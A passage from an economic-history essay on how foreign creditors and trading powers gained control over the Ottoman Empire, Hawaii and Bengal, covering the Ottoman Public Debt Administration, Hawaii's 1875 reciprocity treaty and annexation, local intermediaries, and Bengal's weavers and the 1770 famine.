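Birdal compares this with England after the revolution of 1688, when limits on the king's power also made government borrowing cheaper. But England's own parliament imposed those limits, while the OPDA's council answered to bondholders abroad. When the bondholders' interests matched those of Ottoman subjects, as in the silk districts, both could gain. The council even asked the European powers to allow higher tariffs and end foreigners' tax exemptions, against the policy of its members' own governments. But tobacco growers had no vote on the council and no way to remove the Régie.

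### What the government still controlled

The Ottoman Empire failed the first test of effective sovereignty more clearly in 1914 than in 1881. According to 1914-1918-online's *War Finance (Ottoman Empire)* (2017), the government expected revenue of 28.2 million lira in 1914, of which around 14 million was due to the OPDA. That amount must include taxes pledged to later loans as well as those listed in the decree.

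The government could not easily make up the difference from customs. When the import duty rose from 8 to 11 per cent in 1907, the extra revenue went to the OPDA. The government then sought another four percentage points. France and Russia agreed conditionally, but Britain and Germany withheld their consent while they negotiated over the Baghdad Railway. The government may have obtained the increase later in 1914, since Birdal dates it to that year.

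The Ottoman Empire had far more freedom outside finance. Unlike the government in Cairo, its cabinet had no foreign adviser with a veto over spending, and the sultan could refuse to send troops against tobacco smugglers. The empire fought five wars in the forty years after 1881. Rivalry among the powers helped protect it, since Britain and France had long valued it as a barrier to Russian expansion.

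The outbreak of war in 1914 showed the limits of the creditors' power. On 2 August the government suspended debt payments, including those to the OPDA. The French and British members of the OPDA's council thought the empire could not enter the war if it could not pay its army, so the OPDA tried to stop ministers from seizing its revenue. The plan failed because Germany offered the empire a loan in gold, and in November the empire entered the war against Britain and France.

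The OPDA survived even this. The British Admiralty's intelligence guide *A handbook of Turkey in Europe* (1917) reported that German, Austro-Hungarian, Dutch and Ottoman members were running it and that it still received most of its taxes, though they yielded less. The OPDA had agreed in March 1915 to issue paper money for the Ottoman government, partly because it knew ministers might otherwise take its revenue. The finance minister, Cavid Bey, was also careful with the creditors. He opposed a German plan to take over the Imperial Ottoman Bank because he expected to need its French and British owners after the war.

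## Hawaii: dependence on a single foreign market

Unlike Egypt and the Ottoman Empire, where foreign creditors collected taxes, Hawaii became dependent on a foreign power, the United States, through a trade treaty that its own king had sought. Under the treaty, Hawaii's sugar sales to the United States grew more than tenfold in fourteen years. Then an American tariff law of 1890 eliminated the advantage the treaty had given Hawaiian planters, and the value of exports slumped. In January 1893, a group made up largely of American residents overthrew the monarchy while American troops were ashore in Honolulu.

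### A kingdom in need of a market

King Kamehameha had united the islands by 1810, and Britain and France recognised the kingdom's independence in 1843. Missionaries from New England came in 1820, and they and other foreigners regularly served in the cabinet. Sumner La Croix's *Economic History of Hawaii* describes how the islands had depended on sandalwood and then on visiting whalers, with more than 500 ships a year in the 1850s. As whaling declined, sugar took its place. Sugar sales to California soared during the American Civil War and fell back when it ended in 1865. After that, the main obstacle to sales was the American duty on sugar, which ranged from 20 to 42 per cent between 1850 and 1870.

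The planters therefore wanted a reciprocity treaty, under which Hawaii and the United States would admit each other's goods duty-free. An attempt in 1867 failed. *The Conspiracy That Never Existed* (Zmijewski, 2003) shows that some American officials already wanted to annex the islands. During the negotiations, an American warship whose captain was known to favour annexation anchored off Honolulu without the kingdom's permission. The secretary of state, William Seward, told his minister in Honolulu that if reciprocity and annexation conflicted, annexation was "in every case to be preferred". Henry Peirce, who later became minister there, sounded out senators and found that they would ratify a trade treaty only if they thought it made annexation more likely.

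In February 1874 sugar interests helped elect Kalakaua as king over Queen Emma, who leaned towards Britain. He immediately sought a new treaty, and this time Hawaii got one.

### The treaty of 1875

The two governments signed the reciprocity treaty in Washington on 30 January 1875, and it took effect the next year. The United States agreed to admit Hawaii's unrefined sugar, rice, bananas, hides and a few other products duty-free. Hawaii agreed to do the same for a much longer list of American goods, including machinery, timber, coal, tobacco and cotton cloth. The full text is in a dispatch from Peirce, in *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States*.

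Under Article IV, while the treaty lasted, the king could not lease or hand over any port or other territory to another power, or grant it special rights there. He also could not sign a treaty giving any other nation the same duty-free entry. The United States made no matching promise, so it could admit other countries' sugar on the same terms. Another clause stopped both countries from taxing exports of the listed goods, so the Hawaiian government could not put an export duty on sugar.

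The king had therefore given up part of his control over taxes and foreign policy, but by choice and for a limited time. The treaty would run for seven years, after which either side could end it with twelve months' notice.

Few Americans expected it to change much. Econlib's *Hawaii*, a chapter from an early twentieth-century book on American tariffs, says that supporters mainly feared Britain would acquire the islands. Nobody in the debates expected a large expansion of sugar planting.

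### The sugar boom

The table combines La Croix's figures with an estimate of the duty the American government gave up, calculated at Econlib's rate of two cents a pound.

| | At the start | Early 1880s | Early 1890s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar sold to the United States (million pounds) | 21 (1876) | 114 (1883) | 224.5 (1890) |
| Duty given up on that sugar | $0.4 million | $2.3 million | $4.5 million |
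| Plantation workers | 3,921 (1872) | 10,243 (1882) | 20,536 (1892) |

Most of the duty that the United States gave up went to the Hawaiian planters. The United States still bought most of its sugar from countries whose exporters paid the duty, so the American price included it. Hawaiian planters sold at that price without paying the duty. American consumers got no cheaper sugar, and their government in effect paid the planters a subsidy of two cents a pound.

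Before the treaty, the United States had never imported as much as 20 million pounds of Hawaiian sugar in a year. By 1890 it bought nearly everything Hawaii exported. The sugar it bought that year was worth about $11 million at the island price of about $100 a ton, which was about 85 per cent of Hawaii's $13 million in total exports, and it bought other Hawaiian goods too.

The boom also made it harder for Hawaii to return to its earlier economy. Planters put their profits into mills and irrigation and brought in thousands of contract labourers, mostly from China, Japan and Portugal. Land, labour and money moved into sugar, and the islands began importing wheat, maize and meat that they could have produced themselves.

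### Why the treaty weakened Hawaii's position

La Croix and Grandy (1997), in *The Political Instability of Reciprocal Trade*, argue that the treaty's normal operation was enough to gradually weaken Hawaii's bargaining position. The planters' new investments were profitable only while they could sell to the United States duty-free, so each year of growth gave Hawaii more to lose if the treaty ended.

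Meanwhile, the treaty was becoming more expensive for the United States. Somerville's *A Sweet Deal* cites La Croix and Grandy's estimate that it cost the American government $2.5 million in lost duties in 1882. Hawaii bought only a negligible share of American exports, so few American businesses would have suffered if the treaty had ended. By 1883, when its first seven years were up, groups in the United States were already organising to change or abolish it.

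Economists call the danger to Hawaii "hold-up", which means extracting better terms from a partner who has already made investments worth little outside the relationship. In a hypothetical example, planters in a small country can build mills for 100. The mills will be worth 150 if the planters can sell duty-free to a large country, and 60 if they cannot.

| Invented figures | Before building | After building |
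|---|---|---|
| With market access | Gain of 50 (150 − 100) | Mills worth 150 |
| Without market access | No mills, no gain | Mills worth 60 |
| Cost of losing access | 50 | 90 |

If the planters refuse the treaty before they build, they forgo a gain of 50, but losing it after they build costs them 90, because they have already spent the 100. Suppose the large country now demands a concession worth 70 to renew the treaty. The planters would have refused at the start, but they now accept, since giving up 70 is better than losing 90. They end up with 80 from mills that cost 100, so they are worse off than if they had never signed.

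The size of the problem depends on what the mills would be worth without the treaty. If the planters could sell enough elsewhere to make the mills worth 100, losing access would cost them 50 whether or not they had already built, and they would have no reason to accept a demand for 70. A treaty that lasted as long as the mills would also protect the planters. Hawaii had neither a good enough alternative market nor a long enough treaty. Its treaty guaranteed access for seven years, and mills and irrigation works last much longer than that.

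In Hawaii the planters owned the mills, but the harbour that the United States wanted belonged to the kingdom. A planter could therefore gain from a treaty renewal that took away part of the kingdom's sovereignty. The example treats the small country as a single party, so it overstates how much reason planters who foresaw a future demand had not to build.

### Trade as a source of power

Hirschman's 1945 book, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, gives a more general account of how a state can dominate its neighbours through trade, as Nazi Germany had done in south-eastern Europe. Hirschman traced this power to any government's ability to stop its citizens trading with another country.

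In Hirschman's account, a country's dependence on a trading partner grows with three things: how much it gains from the trade, how long and painful it would be to adjust if the trade stopped, and how strongly the people who live by the trade defend it. Hawaii became more dependent in all three ways after 1876. It gained more as sugar exports grew, the mills would have made adjustment more painful, and the planters, who lived by the trade, became the richest people in the islands.

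Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, tested how unequal such dependence is today. They used a table of trade among 80 economies and 50 industries to calculate, for each of the 3,160 pairs of countries, what both would lose if they stopped trading with each other. In the median pair, one country would lose more than four times as much as the other. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity if they stopped trading with the United States, which would lose about one per cent or less. The losses are unequal mainly because the same lost sales are a smaller fraction of a larger economy. The balance of trade between two countries made almost no difference.

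These are short-run losses from a model with fixed prices, so they overstate the damage once a country has had time to find other customers. Yang and Liu's measure of trade power also rates the United States as less powerful than its size would suggest, according to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). But short-run losses matter most in a negotiation under threat, and Hawaii in the 1880s was far smaller relative to the United States than Canada is now.

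### Pearl Harbor and the constitution of 1887

In December 1884 the two governments agreed to extend the treaty for another seven years. The American Senate then added an article, according to the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *December 6, 1885*. The final text, in the U.S. Statutes at Large's *Supplementary Convention*, gave the United States the exclusive right to enter the harbour of Pearl River, now Pearl Harbor, and to keep a coaling and repair station there. The Senate approved this version on 20 January 1887. The treaty of 1875 had only barred Hawaii from giving a port to any other country.

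Kalakaua opposed the demand. In July his opponents, most of them white businessmen and professionals, took over the government with the help of a small militia. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Historian on how tariffs played a role in the overthrow* (2025), an interview with the historian Ronald Williams Jr., dates the coup to 6 July and connects it to the sugar companies' anxiety about renewing the treaty. The rebels made the king accept a new cabinet and a new constitution, called the Bayonet Constitution because he signed it under threat of force. He could no longer dismiss his ministers without a vote of the legislature, so he failed the second test of sovereignty. The constitution also let American and European residents vote. A September election produced a pro-American government, and on 20 October the king ratified the treaty extension, including the Pearl Harbor article.

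This looks like a clear case of hold-up. The United States waited until the planters had invested, then asked for something it had not obtained in 1875, and got it within a year of the Senate's vote. But the treaty was not the only cause of the coup. Andrade's *The Hawaiian Coinage Controversy* describes a series of political and economic troubles between 1880 and 1886 that worsened existing class and racial hostility until the country was close to class warfare. The rebels had other grievances against Kalakaua and might have moved against him anyway. The treaty best explains why the new government quickly accepted a demand that the king had resisted.

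The United States did nothing with Pearl Harbor for the rest of the treaty's term. At first the concession was useful mainly because it kept other navies out.

### The McKinley Tariff

The extension seemed to guarantee the planters' position until 1894. In 1890, however, the American Congress passed the McKinley Tariff, which removed the duty on raw sugar from every country and paid American growers a bounty of two cents a pound. Hawaiian sugar still entered duty-free, as the treaty required, but it lost its tariff advantage over sugar from Cuba, Java and Brazil and now had to compete with subsidized sugar from Louisiana.

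Congress had complied with the treaty, which guaranteed Hawaii duty-free entry but not an advantage over other countries, although all the planters' extra profit came from that advantage. The United States was free to offer other countries the same terms, but Article IV forbade Hawaii to give other nations the terms it gave the United States.

Econlib reports that the price of sugar in the islands fell from $100 to $60 a ton, supposedly in a single day. That $40 drop equals two cents a pound, the value of the lost advantage. Hawaii's exports had boomed since the treaty began, but they fell from $13 million in 1890 to $10 million in 1891 and $8 million in 1892, a drop of almost two-fifths in two years.

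The severity of the depression is less certain. Castle (1999), in *U.S. Commercial Policy and Hawai'i, 1890–1894*, writes that by the summer of 1892 sugar was selling for less than it cost to produce, land values and bank deposits had fallen, and stores had closed. According to Econlib, the planters mostly had to give up the extravagance of earlier years, and sugar output stopped growing but did not shrink. The two accounts are largely consistent, because owners of an existing mill will keep running it as long as the price covers their operating costs, even if they will never earn back what they paid for it.

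### Whether the damage was deliberate

Some historians have suspected that the American government used the tariff to undermine the Hawaiian monarchy. Castle examined the politics behind the tariff and found that Hawaii played very little part. William McKinley, the congressman who sponsored the bill, had promised duty-free sugar to voters in the western states to lower their cost of living. The secretary of state, James Blaine, objected that the United States would get nothing in return. He wanted to offer free entry only to countries that lowered their own duties on American goods, hoping to open Latin American markets to flour, pork and manufactures. The two men fought over this all summer, and in September Congress passed a compromise that let the president use the duties on sugar and a few other products to bargain with other countries.

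Cuba's experience supports Castle's reading. The same law helped Cuba, whose exports to the United States rose from $62 million in 1891 to $79 million in 1893. Then in 1894 a new Congress, under pressure from Louisiana planters and short of revenue, restored the duty on foreign sugar. Cuba's trade fell sharply, and Castle thinks this helped bring on its revolt against Spain the next year. Hawaii, still exempt under its treaty, boomed again. Two American tariff laws in four years had each helped one economy and hurt the other, and Congress paid little attention to the consequences for Hawaii in either debate.

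La Croix and Grandy nevertheless describe the American conduct of 1890 as opportunistic. If they mean only that Congress felt free to change the terms because Hawaii could do little in response, this fits Castle's findings. But hold-up involves demanding something, and Congress demanded nothing from Hawaii. It damaged the Hawaiian economy unintentionally, and could do so only because the kingdom had come to rely so heavily on one foreign tariff.

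But Blaine soon tried to use the damage to his advantage. He had long regarded Hawaii as effectively an American protectorate. In 1891 he opened talks with Henry Carter, the Hawaiian minister in Washington, who had signed both earlier agreements for the king. Blaine offered Hawaiian planters the same bounty as American growers. In return, he wanted a permanent treaty and a permanent naval station at Pearl Harbor. Hawaii would have to inform the United States before making a treaty with any other power, and American troops could land to restore order whenever American citizens or property were in danger.

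At two cents a pound, the bounty would have been worth about $4.5 million a year on Hawaii's 1890 sales, more than a third of the kingdom's total export earnings. But Kalakaua had died in January 1891, and his sister and successor, Queen Liliuokalani, rejected every part of the proposal. Hawaii could therefore still pass the third test of sovereignty, refusing a treaty, even during a depression. By then, however, refusing cost the richest people in the country money, and many businessmen and planters who had opposed annexation now saw it as the only way to get the bounty.

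### The overthrow of 1893

In January 1893 the queen proposed a new constitution that would restore some of the monarchy's powers, and her opponents organised to remove her. The American minister, John L. Stevens, called troops ashore from the warship Boston, supposedly to protect American lives and property. On 17 January the rebels declared a provisional government, and Stevens recognised it. The queen gave up her authority under protest, saying that she was yielding to the United States and expected its government to reinstate her.

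Four weeks later, on 14 February, the provisional government's commissioners signed a treaty in Washington to cede the islands to the United States. In a letter published by the U.S. Department of State, the secretary of state called this a full and absolute cession. The treaty, whose text is held by the University of Hawaii at Manoa Library, would have let an American commissioner veto any act of the Hawaiian government until Congress decided otherwise.

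President Grover Cleveland, who took office in March, withdrew the treaty and sent James Blount to investigate. In his report, also published by the U.S. Department of State, Blount wrote that when he arrived, troops from the Boston were doing military duty for the provisional government and the American flag was flying over its offices. Stevens had declared a protectorate to last while the two sides negotiated annexation. A century later, a resolution before the U.S. Congress apologised to Native Hawaiians for the part that "citizens and agents of the United States" had played in the overthrow.

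Castle's findings apply only to the tariff. He writes that President Benjamin Harrison's administration, which Blaine had served until 1892, tacitly approved of the overthrow. Seward's instructions and Peirce's conversations with senators also show that some Americans had wanted the islands long before the sugar boom. The evidence fits an account in which Congress caused the slump while thinking about other matters, and a few American officials who did want Hawaii took advantage of the political crisis that followed.

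The slump does not fully explain the overthrow either. The queen's constitution triggered it, and the hostility between the monarchy and its white opponents was older than the tariff. Those opponents had already carried out a coup in 1887, at the height of the boom, but they kept the king on his throne and settled for controlling his cabinet. In 1893 they abolished the monarchy and within a month applied to join the United States. The loss of the sugar advantage probably explains much of that change, though the planters disagreed about annexation.

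Hawaii lost control in two stages. While exports were still growing every year, the king lost his power over the cabinet and the kingdom lost exclusive control of its best harbour. The kingdom fell only after the economy had begun to decline.

### Annexation

Cleveland opposed annexation but would not use his power to restore the queen to the throne. The provisional government declared a republic in 1894, with voting rules that protected its control. That year's American tariff restored the planters' advantage, and prosperity returned.

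The campaign for annexation continued despite Hawaii's prosperity. After the treaty's second seven-year term ended in 1894, the United States could cancel the agreement with a year's notice. As Econlib points out, the planters now depended on an agreement that could disappear at any time, and only full membership of the United States would make their position safe. After McKinley became president in 1897, his administration signed a second annexation treaty. Native Hawaiians petitioned against it, and the Senate did not approve it.

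The war with Spain in 1898 increased support in Congress for annexing Hawaii, because the islands were a useful stop on the way to the fighting in the Philippines. In July, Congress annexed them by a joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each house. Hawaii formally became an American territory in 1900.

An Econlib chapter describes the whole episode as a mistake for the United States. By 1913 the exemption for Hawaiian sugar was worth $12 million to $15 million a year to the planters, at the expense of American consumers. In the chapter's view, all those consumers got in return was a stepping stone to the Philippines, a possession almost as unprofitable.

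## Local people who profited from foreign control

Most of the men who overthrew Hawaii's monarchy in 1893 lived in the islands, and several had been born there. Outsiders in Bengal, Egypt and the Ottoman Empire also relied on local intermediaries, residents who benefited from supplying them with credit, information, labour or political support.

### Robinson's theory

The British historian Ronald Robinson, Gallagher's co-author, put such people at the centre of his explanation of empire. In his 1972 essay *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism*, he asked how a handful of European officials had managed to control large societies in Africa and Asia, and how fairly small nationalist groups later persuaded them to leave. He argued that Europeans depended on local people who had their own reasons to cooperate. According to Attard, this idea explained how both formal and informal empire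 worked in practice.

In Robinson's account, an intermediary had to keep bargains with both the Europeans, who offered trade, loans or protection, and his own society, where people would follow him only if he looked after their interests too. If the Europeans demanded too much, he lost his following or changed sides. The Europeans then had to find someone else, govern more directly or leave. The theory therefore predicts that foreign control will change form when intermediaries withdraw.

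Robinson called these people collaborators. In *Cooperation and Empire*, Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues point out that many readers cannot take the word neutrally because it recalls those who worked with the Nazi occupiers of Europe. They prefer "cooperation" for most cases, but warn that this word can make an exploitative relationship sound friendly.

Profiting from foreign trade, cooperating with foreigners and intending to hand them power are three different things. A farmer who gets a better price for his cotton profits from foreign trade without helping foreigners to rule. A banker who lends to a foreign company cooperates with it, but may expect the local government to last. Very few people set out to hand over power. Historians can often find out who made money, but intentions are much harder to establish.

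Some people did serve the new rulers knowing what those rulers would do. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had worked for the Mughals and the nawabs, offered his services to the British in the 1770s. He also described how misrule by East India Company officials was draining Bengal's wealth. Bührer and colleagues reserve the word "collaboration" for cases like his, and cite Bayly's phrase for such men, "uneasy collaborators".

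### The Jagat Seths and Mir Jafar

The Jagat Seths were a Jain banking family, originally from Rajasthan, whose title meant "bankers of the world". Outlook India's *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj* describes how they became indispensable. When the roads grew too dangerous for convoys of bullion, Nawab Murshid Quli Khan sent Bengal's annual tribute to Delhi through their credit network. They also controlled the mint, so the Company needed them to turn its imported silver into rupees.

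In 1757 the Seths gave money and influence to the plot against Siraj-ud-Daula. The Week's *Bankrolling a battle* (2020) calls Mahtab Rai, the head of the family, Clive's most powerful partner. The military history site Weapons and Warfare says merchants from Patna first discussed removing the nawab, and that the Seths doubted he could provide the security that trade needed. The plotters feared the Company would exploit the situation, but it had money and soldiers. The letters Chaudhury cited make it doubtful that the merchants acted first.

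The bankers apparently wanted a different nawab, and they had reason to think they could safely replace the current one. Their family had backed another seizure of the throne in 1740 and prospered under the winner. That experience gave them no sign that replacing a nawab would end the nawabs' power.

Mir Jafar, a general whom Siraj-ud-Daula had demoted, gained the throne but kept it for only three years. The Company restored him in 1763, when it needed a replacement for Mir Qasim, and he died two years later. The National Army Museum describes him as little more than a puppet who gave up control of Bengal in his treaties with the British.

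The Seths lost more than he did. The study *Negotiated Physical Spaces and the Economic Landscapes in Early Colonial Bengal* dates the family's greatest wealth to early 1757. Mir Qasim later had two of its leading members killed. After 1765 the Company controlled the revenue and no longer imported silver to buy cloth, which must have damaged both of the family's main businesses. Merchants from Kashmir, Multan and elsewhere had once come to Bengal in caravans of thousands, but the Company's employees and their agents drove them away between 1757 and 1772.

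Other Indian financiers profited more from the Company. In an interview with Counterview (2019), the historian William Dalrymple said that the Company sold them bonds with a guaranteed return, the safest investment available, and bought arms with the money. But *Banias and the British*, an article on credit in western India, describes how British officials in the early nineteenth century wanted to curb the bankers they had once relied on. In 1807 a senior official in Bombay proposed a general bank that would take over the transfer of money across India.

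### The Galata bankers

Galata was the banking district of Constantinople. Its bankers, many of them from Greek, Armenian and Jewish families, made short-term loans to the Ottoman treasury, which repaid them with money borrowed abroad. They therefore had a reason to favour more foreign borrowing even when the state could not afford it.

They got their best deal after the government defaulted in 1875. The six taxes they collected with the Imperial Ottoman Bank passed to the Ottoman Public Debt Administration (OPDA) in 1881, and in return they and the bank got first claim on the OPDA's revenue. Their fixed annual payment was 6.7 per cent of what the government had owed them, though part of it was repayment of the debt. Other bondholders shared what was left.

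The bankers had wanted to collect the taxes themselves, so they probably had not planned to put foreigners in charge. They gave up their own tax administration in exchange for a safer income. Over time they also lost much of their importance to the treasury, because a government that could borrow cheaply in Paris or London needed fewer expensive advances from Galata.

### Egypt's large landowners

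Large landowners in Egypt grew cotton for export and paid some of the land tax that serviced the foreign loans. They profited from high cotton prices, and those with privileged estates also paid low taxes. But they were also creditors of the state, because they had paid tax in advance under the mukabala law. European control at first threatened them because the bondholders wanted the same revenue.

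Many landowners resisted, first through the national cabinet of 1879. After it failed, they recovered only part of their advances under the Law of Liquidation, and some supported the Urabi movement. Muhammad Sultan Pasha, a rich landowner who presided over the chamber, at first backed its claims but joined Khedive Tewfik as war approached. Men like him had reason to fear an army that no longer obeyed the khedive and peasants who might follow its example.

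After the invasion, landowners supplied many of the ministers who signed British advisers' decisions. Landowners kept their estates and gained from better irrigation, but their chamber lost the say it had claimed over the budget.

This arrangement lasted until enough of the local people who profited from it withdrew. Landowners helped lead the nationalist movement that began in 1919. In the winter of 1921–22 the British could not find an Egyptian politician willing to form a government on their terms, and in February 1922 they ended the protectorate. They kept their troops in the country and reserved several powers, so foreign control had changed form, as Robinson's theory predicts.

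### Hawaii's sugar planters

The planters of Hawaii are harder to classify as local or foreign. Many were either sons of American missionaries, born in the islands, or immigrants who had become subjects of the king. They supplied the United States with sugar, formed a party loyal to it in Honolulu and eventually set up a government that asked for annexation. In return, they could sell in the American market duty-free.

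Defenders of the reciprocity treaty denied that it threatened the Hawaiian kingdom. In *The Reciprocity Treaty with Hawaii* (1886), Boutwell wrote that the treaty "makes permanent its political independence". He was legal counsel to the Hawaiian legation in Washington and wanted to stop Congress from ending the treaty. But his pamphlet also reprinted an 1883 report in which a committee of the House of Representatives welcomed the "satisfactory political influence" that the treaty had given the United States over the Hawaiian government. Boutwell could accept both statements because he was defending Hawaii's independence only from powers other than the United States. The danger he described was that Hawaii would seek "other alliances", for example with Australia or Canada.

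The sugar industry was also divided. Claus Spreckels, a Californian sugar magnate with plantations in Hawaii, lent money to King Kalakaua and his premier, Walter Murray Gibson, and expected favours in return. In 1883 he supplied the kingdom with silver coins with a face value of a million dollars, stamped with the king's profile, in exchange for a million dollars of 6 per cent gold bonds. The silver in the coins was worth less than their face value, and Andrade estimates his extra profit at about $150,000.

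Other businessmen feared that the silver would cause inflation and drive gold out of circulation. Three of them sued to stop it, including Sanford Dole, who was born in Honolulu to missionaries and later headed the provisional government of 1893. The court let the coins circulate. The opposition then got a new currency law through the legislature, but Gibson's government did little to carry it out. Some of the hostility behind the coup of 1887 therefore came from a quarrel over how the kingdom managed its money, in which one of the richest men in sugar sided with the king.

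For years, many planters had good reason to oppose annexation, because they relied on contract labourers, many of them Chinese, and American law restricted both contract labour and Chinese immigration. The McKinley Tariff's bounty for American growers made annexation more attractive to many planters. Spreckels still opposed it, as did Theo Davies, a British sugar merchant in Honolulu who supported the royal family. When American labour law took effect in 1900, the planters lost their contract system but kept permanent access to the American market.

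### Why each can gain while all lose

A group can damage itself even if every member acts sensibly. In an invented example, a foreign company offers each of ten merchants a deal. A merchant who accepts gains 5, but each deal weakens the local government that protects all ten, and each of them loses 1 as a result. Accepting therefore leaves a merchant 4 better off than refusing. He also loses 1 for every other merchant who accepts, whether or not he accepts himself.

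| Invented figures: number of other merchants who deal | His result if he refuses | His result if he deals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +4 |
| 4 | −4 | 0 |
| 9 | −9 | −5 |

Each merchant is better off by 4 if he deals, whatever the others do, so all ten deal and each loses 5. If all had refused, nobody would have lost anything. A merchant who understands this still can't help himself by refusing alone, because he would lose 9 instead of 5 while the others dealt. The group needs a way to bind its members, such as a fine of more than 4 for anyone who deals. Usually the government would have to impose the fine, but the deals are weakening the government.

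The trade passes in Bengal come close to this. An Indian merchant who bought a pass from a Company employee avoided duty on his goods, but the lost revenue weakened the nawab, on whom all merchants depended for order. The plot of 1757 fits less well, because the Seths and the generals were few enough to coordinate, and they did. They misjudged what the Company would do after it won.

The result also changes if most of the cost falls on other people. Suppose each deal still costs 10, but the merchants together bear only 3 and peasants bear the other 7. If all ten merchants make deals, each gains 5 and loses 3, leaving him 2 better off, while the peasants lose 70 in total. The merchants now have no reason to stop one another. Hawaii was more like this, because the planters kept most of the profits from the treaty while the kingdom gave up the harbour.

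### Whether outsiders could have managed without them

Clive would probably have failed in 1757 if Mir Jafar had fought him. By the Battle of Buxar, seven years later, the Company no longer needed help from an enemy general, but it still needed Indian soldiers, who made up most of its force.

According to *An Economic History of India 1707–1857*, many warlords joined the rebellion against the Company in 1857, while merchants and bankers supported the Company and helped defeat the rebellion. The OPDA depended on local people to collect its taxes.

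This makes Robinson's theory convincing but hard to disprove. No empire could send enough of its own people to govern a large country, so a historian will always find local helpers. Bührer and colleagues concede that the thesis may be partly a truism. It becomes more useful when we ask how easily outsiders could replace a particular helper. When Mir Qasim turned against the Company, it brought back Mir Jafar. When Sharif resigned over Sudan in 1884, Nubar replaced him as Egypt's prime minister. One man's refusal changed little if a rival was willing to take his place. In 1921, the British were in real difficulty because no replacement would accept their terms.

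Some intermediaries also had few better choices. The Seths could have stayed loyal to a nawab they distrusted, but they could not have known that his successor's protectors would be worse. The Nizam, who ruled Hyderabad in southern India, made a similar choice. Bührer and colleagues describe how he first asked for British troops to fight his Indian rivals, and how the British used the arrangement to control him once he depended on them. Egypt's landowners had an alternative plan in 1879 but lacked the money to carry it out. The Hawaiian planters had the most freedom, because many were already rich and the queen was not threatening their market.

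### Who gets the blame

Popular accounts often treat intermediaries as traitors. The Business Standard's *Jagat Seth of Bengal* says that the Seths, with Mir Jafar, "sold the country" to the Company. This charge assumes a national loyalty that few people in eighteenth-century Bengal would have recognised, and that the bankers knew how events would turn out. It also draws attention away from the Company's officials, who conspired against a ruler with whom they had just signed a treaty and took large payments for removing him.

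The economic historian Tirthankar Roy, quoted in a book review in Open, argues nearly the opposite. He rejects the idea that Europeans simply conquered unwilling Indians, because many Indians trusted the British more than each other and helped the Company build a state. Roy is right that people made choices, and the financiers' money is good evidence of what they preferred, but it isn't evidence of what weavers or peasants wanted. Bührer and colleagues warn that even a signed agreement can mislead, because empires liked to have proof of local consent and often used force to get it.

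The same problem affects the history of Hawaii. *Revolution, Imperialism, and the Hawaiian Monarchy* (Paige 2014) traces the coup of 1893 to conflicts between the kingdom's native elite and its privileged Western subjects, and considers it independent of American foreign policy. Paige attributes the American role to a "rogue" diplomat, John L. Stevens. Local quarrels explain much of the hostility to the queen, but President Harrison's administration signed an annexation treaty with the rebels so quickly that it is hard to attribute the American role to one diplomat.

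## Who prospered, who was harmed and who noticed

The bankers, landowners and planters who worked with outsiders were a small part of each country's population. Most people grew rice, wove cloth, picked cotton or cut cane. Their experience is the best test of the claim that outsiders can take control of a prospering society without visible harm. That claim combines four things that need separate evidence:

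- total growth in trade, revenue or output;
- the distribution of the gains;
- harm that people suffered, such as hunger, forced labour or the loss of land;
- harm that people able to act noticed and traced to foreign control.

Output can grow while many people become poorer, and people can suffer without any minister hearing of it. A minister who does hear of it may wrongly blame the weather. Harm that comes after the state has lost control is also too late to serve as a warning.

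### Bengal's weavers

Exports from Bengal grew quickly after the East India Company took power, but Om Prakash's work on the textile trade shows that the weavers did not share in the growth. In the early eighteenth century, a weaver usually took a cash advance from a merchant to buy yarn and live on while he worked. If another buyer offered more for the finished cloth, he could return the advance and sell elsewhere.

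After the Battle of Plassey in 1757, the Company's agents began to force advances on weavers, forbid them to work for anyone else and set the price of their cloth. William Bolts, a former Company merchant, wrote in 1772 that the agents paid at least 15 per cent less than the open-market price, and in some places 40 per cent less. He also described agents imprisoning and flogging weavers who sold to others. Bolts had a grudge, since the Company had expelled him from Bengal, but Prakash also concludes that coercion had replaced the market in setting the terms. Weavers were getting a smaller share of the cloth's value even though Bengal was exporting more of it.

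### The famine of 1770

The famine began four years after the Company received the diwani. The rains were poor in 1768 and failed across much of Bengal and Bihar in 1769, and smallpox spread at the same time. In 1770 rice cost about six times as much as in 1768. In the textile districts of Malda and Purnea, a third to a half of the dead were spinners and weavers, who had to buy their food.

Company officials at the time thought a third of the population, about ten million people, had died. Many later accounts repeat this, and the Environment & Society Portal still gives ten million as the upper figure. But nobody had counted the population, and officials who saw an empty village could not tell whether its people had died or moved away. The historian Rajat Datta estimates that about 1.2 million people died. The demographer Tim Dyson finds ten million barely credible but offers no other figure.

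The Company's tax receipts barely reflected the disaster. In January 1770 its governor, John Cartier, proposed lowering the land tax by about 7 per cent in the worst-affected districts. Ten days later he changed his mind because people were still paying. On the advice of its Indian deputy, Muhammad Reza Khan, the council then raised the tax by 10 per cent to meet its revenue target. In 1772 Warren Hastings reported to London that the Company had collected more in 1771 than in 1768, despite the deaths, and explained that officials had kept the revenue up by force.

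Historians disagree about how far the Company was to blame for the Bengal famine of 1770. Bandopadhyay (2023), in *The Bengal Famine of 1770 and State Formation in Two Spaces*, argues that the British caused it through greed, neglect and ignorance, but acknowledges that most scholars hold the milder view that the Company neither directly caused the famine nor did much to relieve it. *Colonial India and the Bengal Famine*, a doctoral dissertation, blames the Company's tax system for making the famine worse and disrupting relief.

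*Were Indian Famines 'Natural' Or 'Manmade'?* (Roy, 2016) argues that political explanations of Indian famines overstate what governments could do. They had little money and knew little about the climate, and moving grain was expensive. *The Permanent Settlement and the Emergence of a British State* (Roy, 2023) describes how the Company's officers could not tell what an estate was able to pay and suspected landholders of hiding their income. That suspicion would have made it hard for them to recognise real distress.

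The Company could more plausibly plead ignorance for its weak relief effort than for its taxes. By February 1770 the council knew the harvest had been poor and was discussing leniency for farmers who could not pay, yet it still raised the tax. It also bought 120,000 maunds of rice (more than 4,000 tons) for its army, while Company employees and their Indian agents cornered local grain supplies. The drought caused the shortage, but these decisions probably increased the number of deaths. Nobody can calculate by how much, because Bengal had also suffered food shortages under the nawabs.

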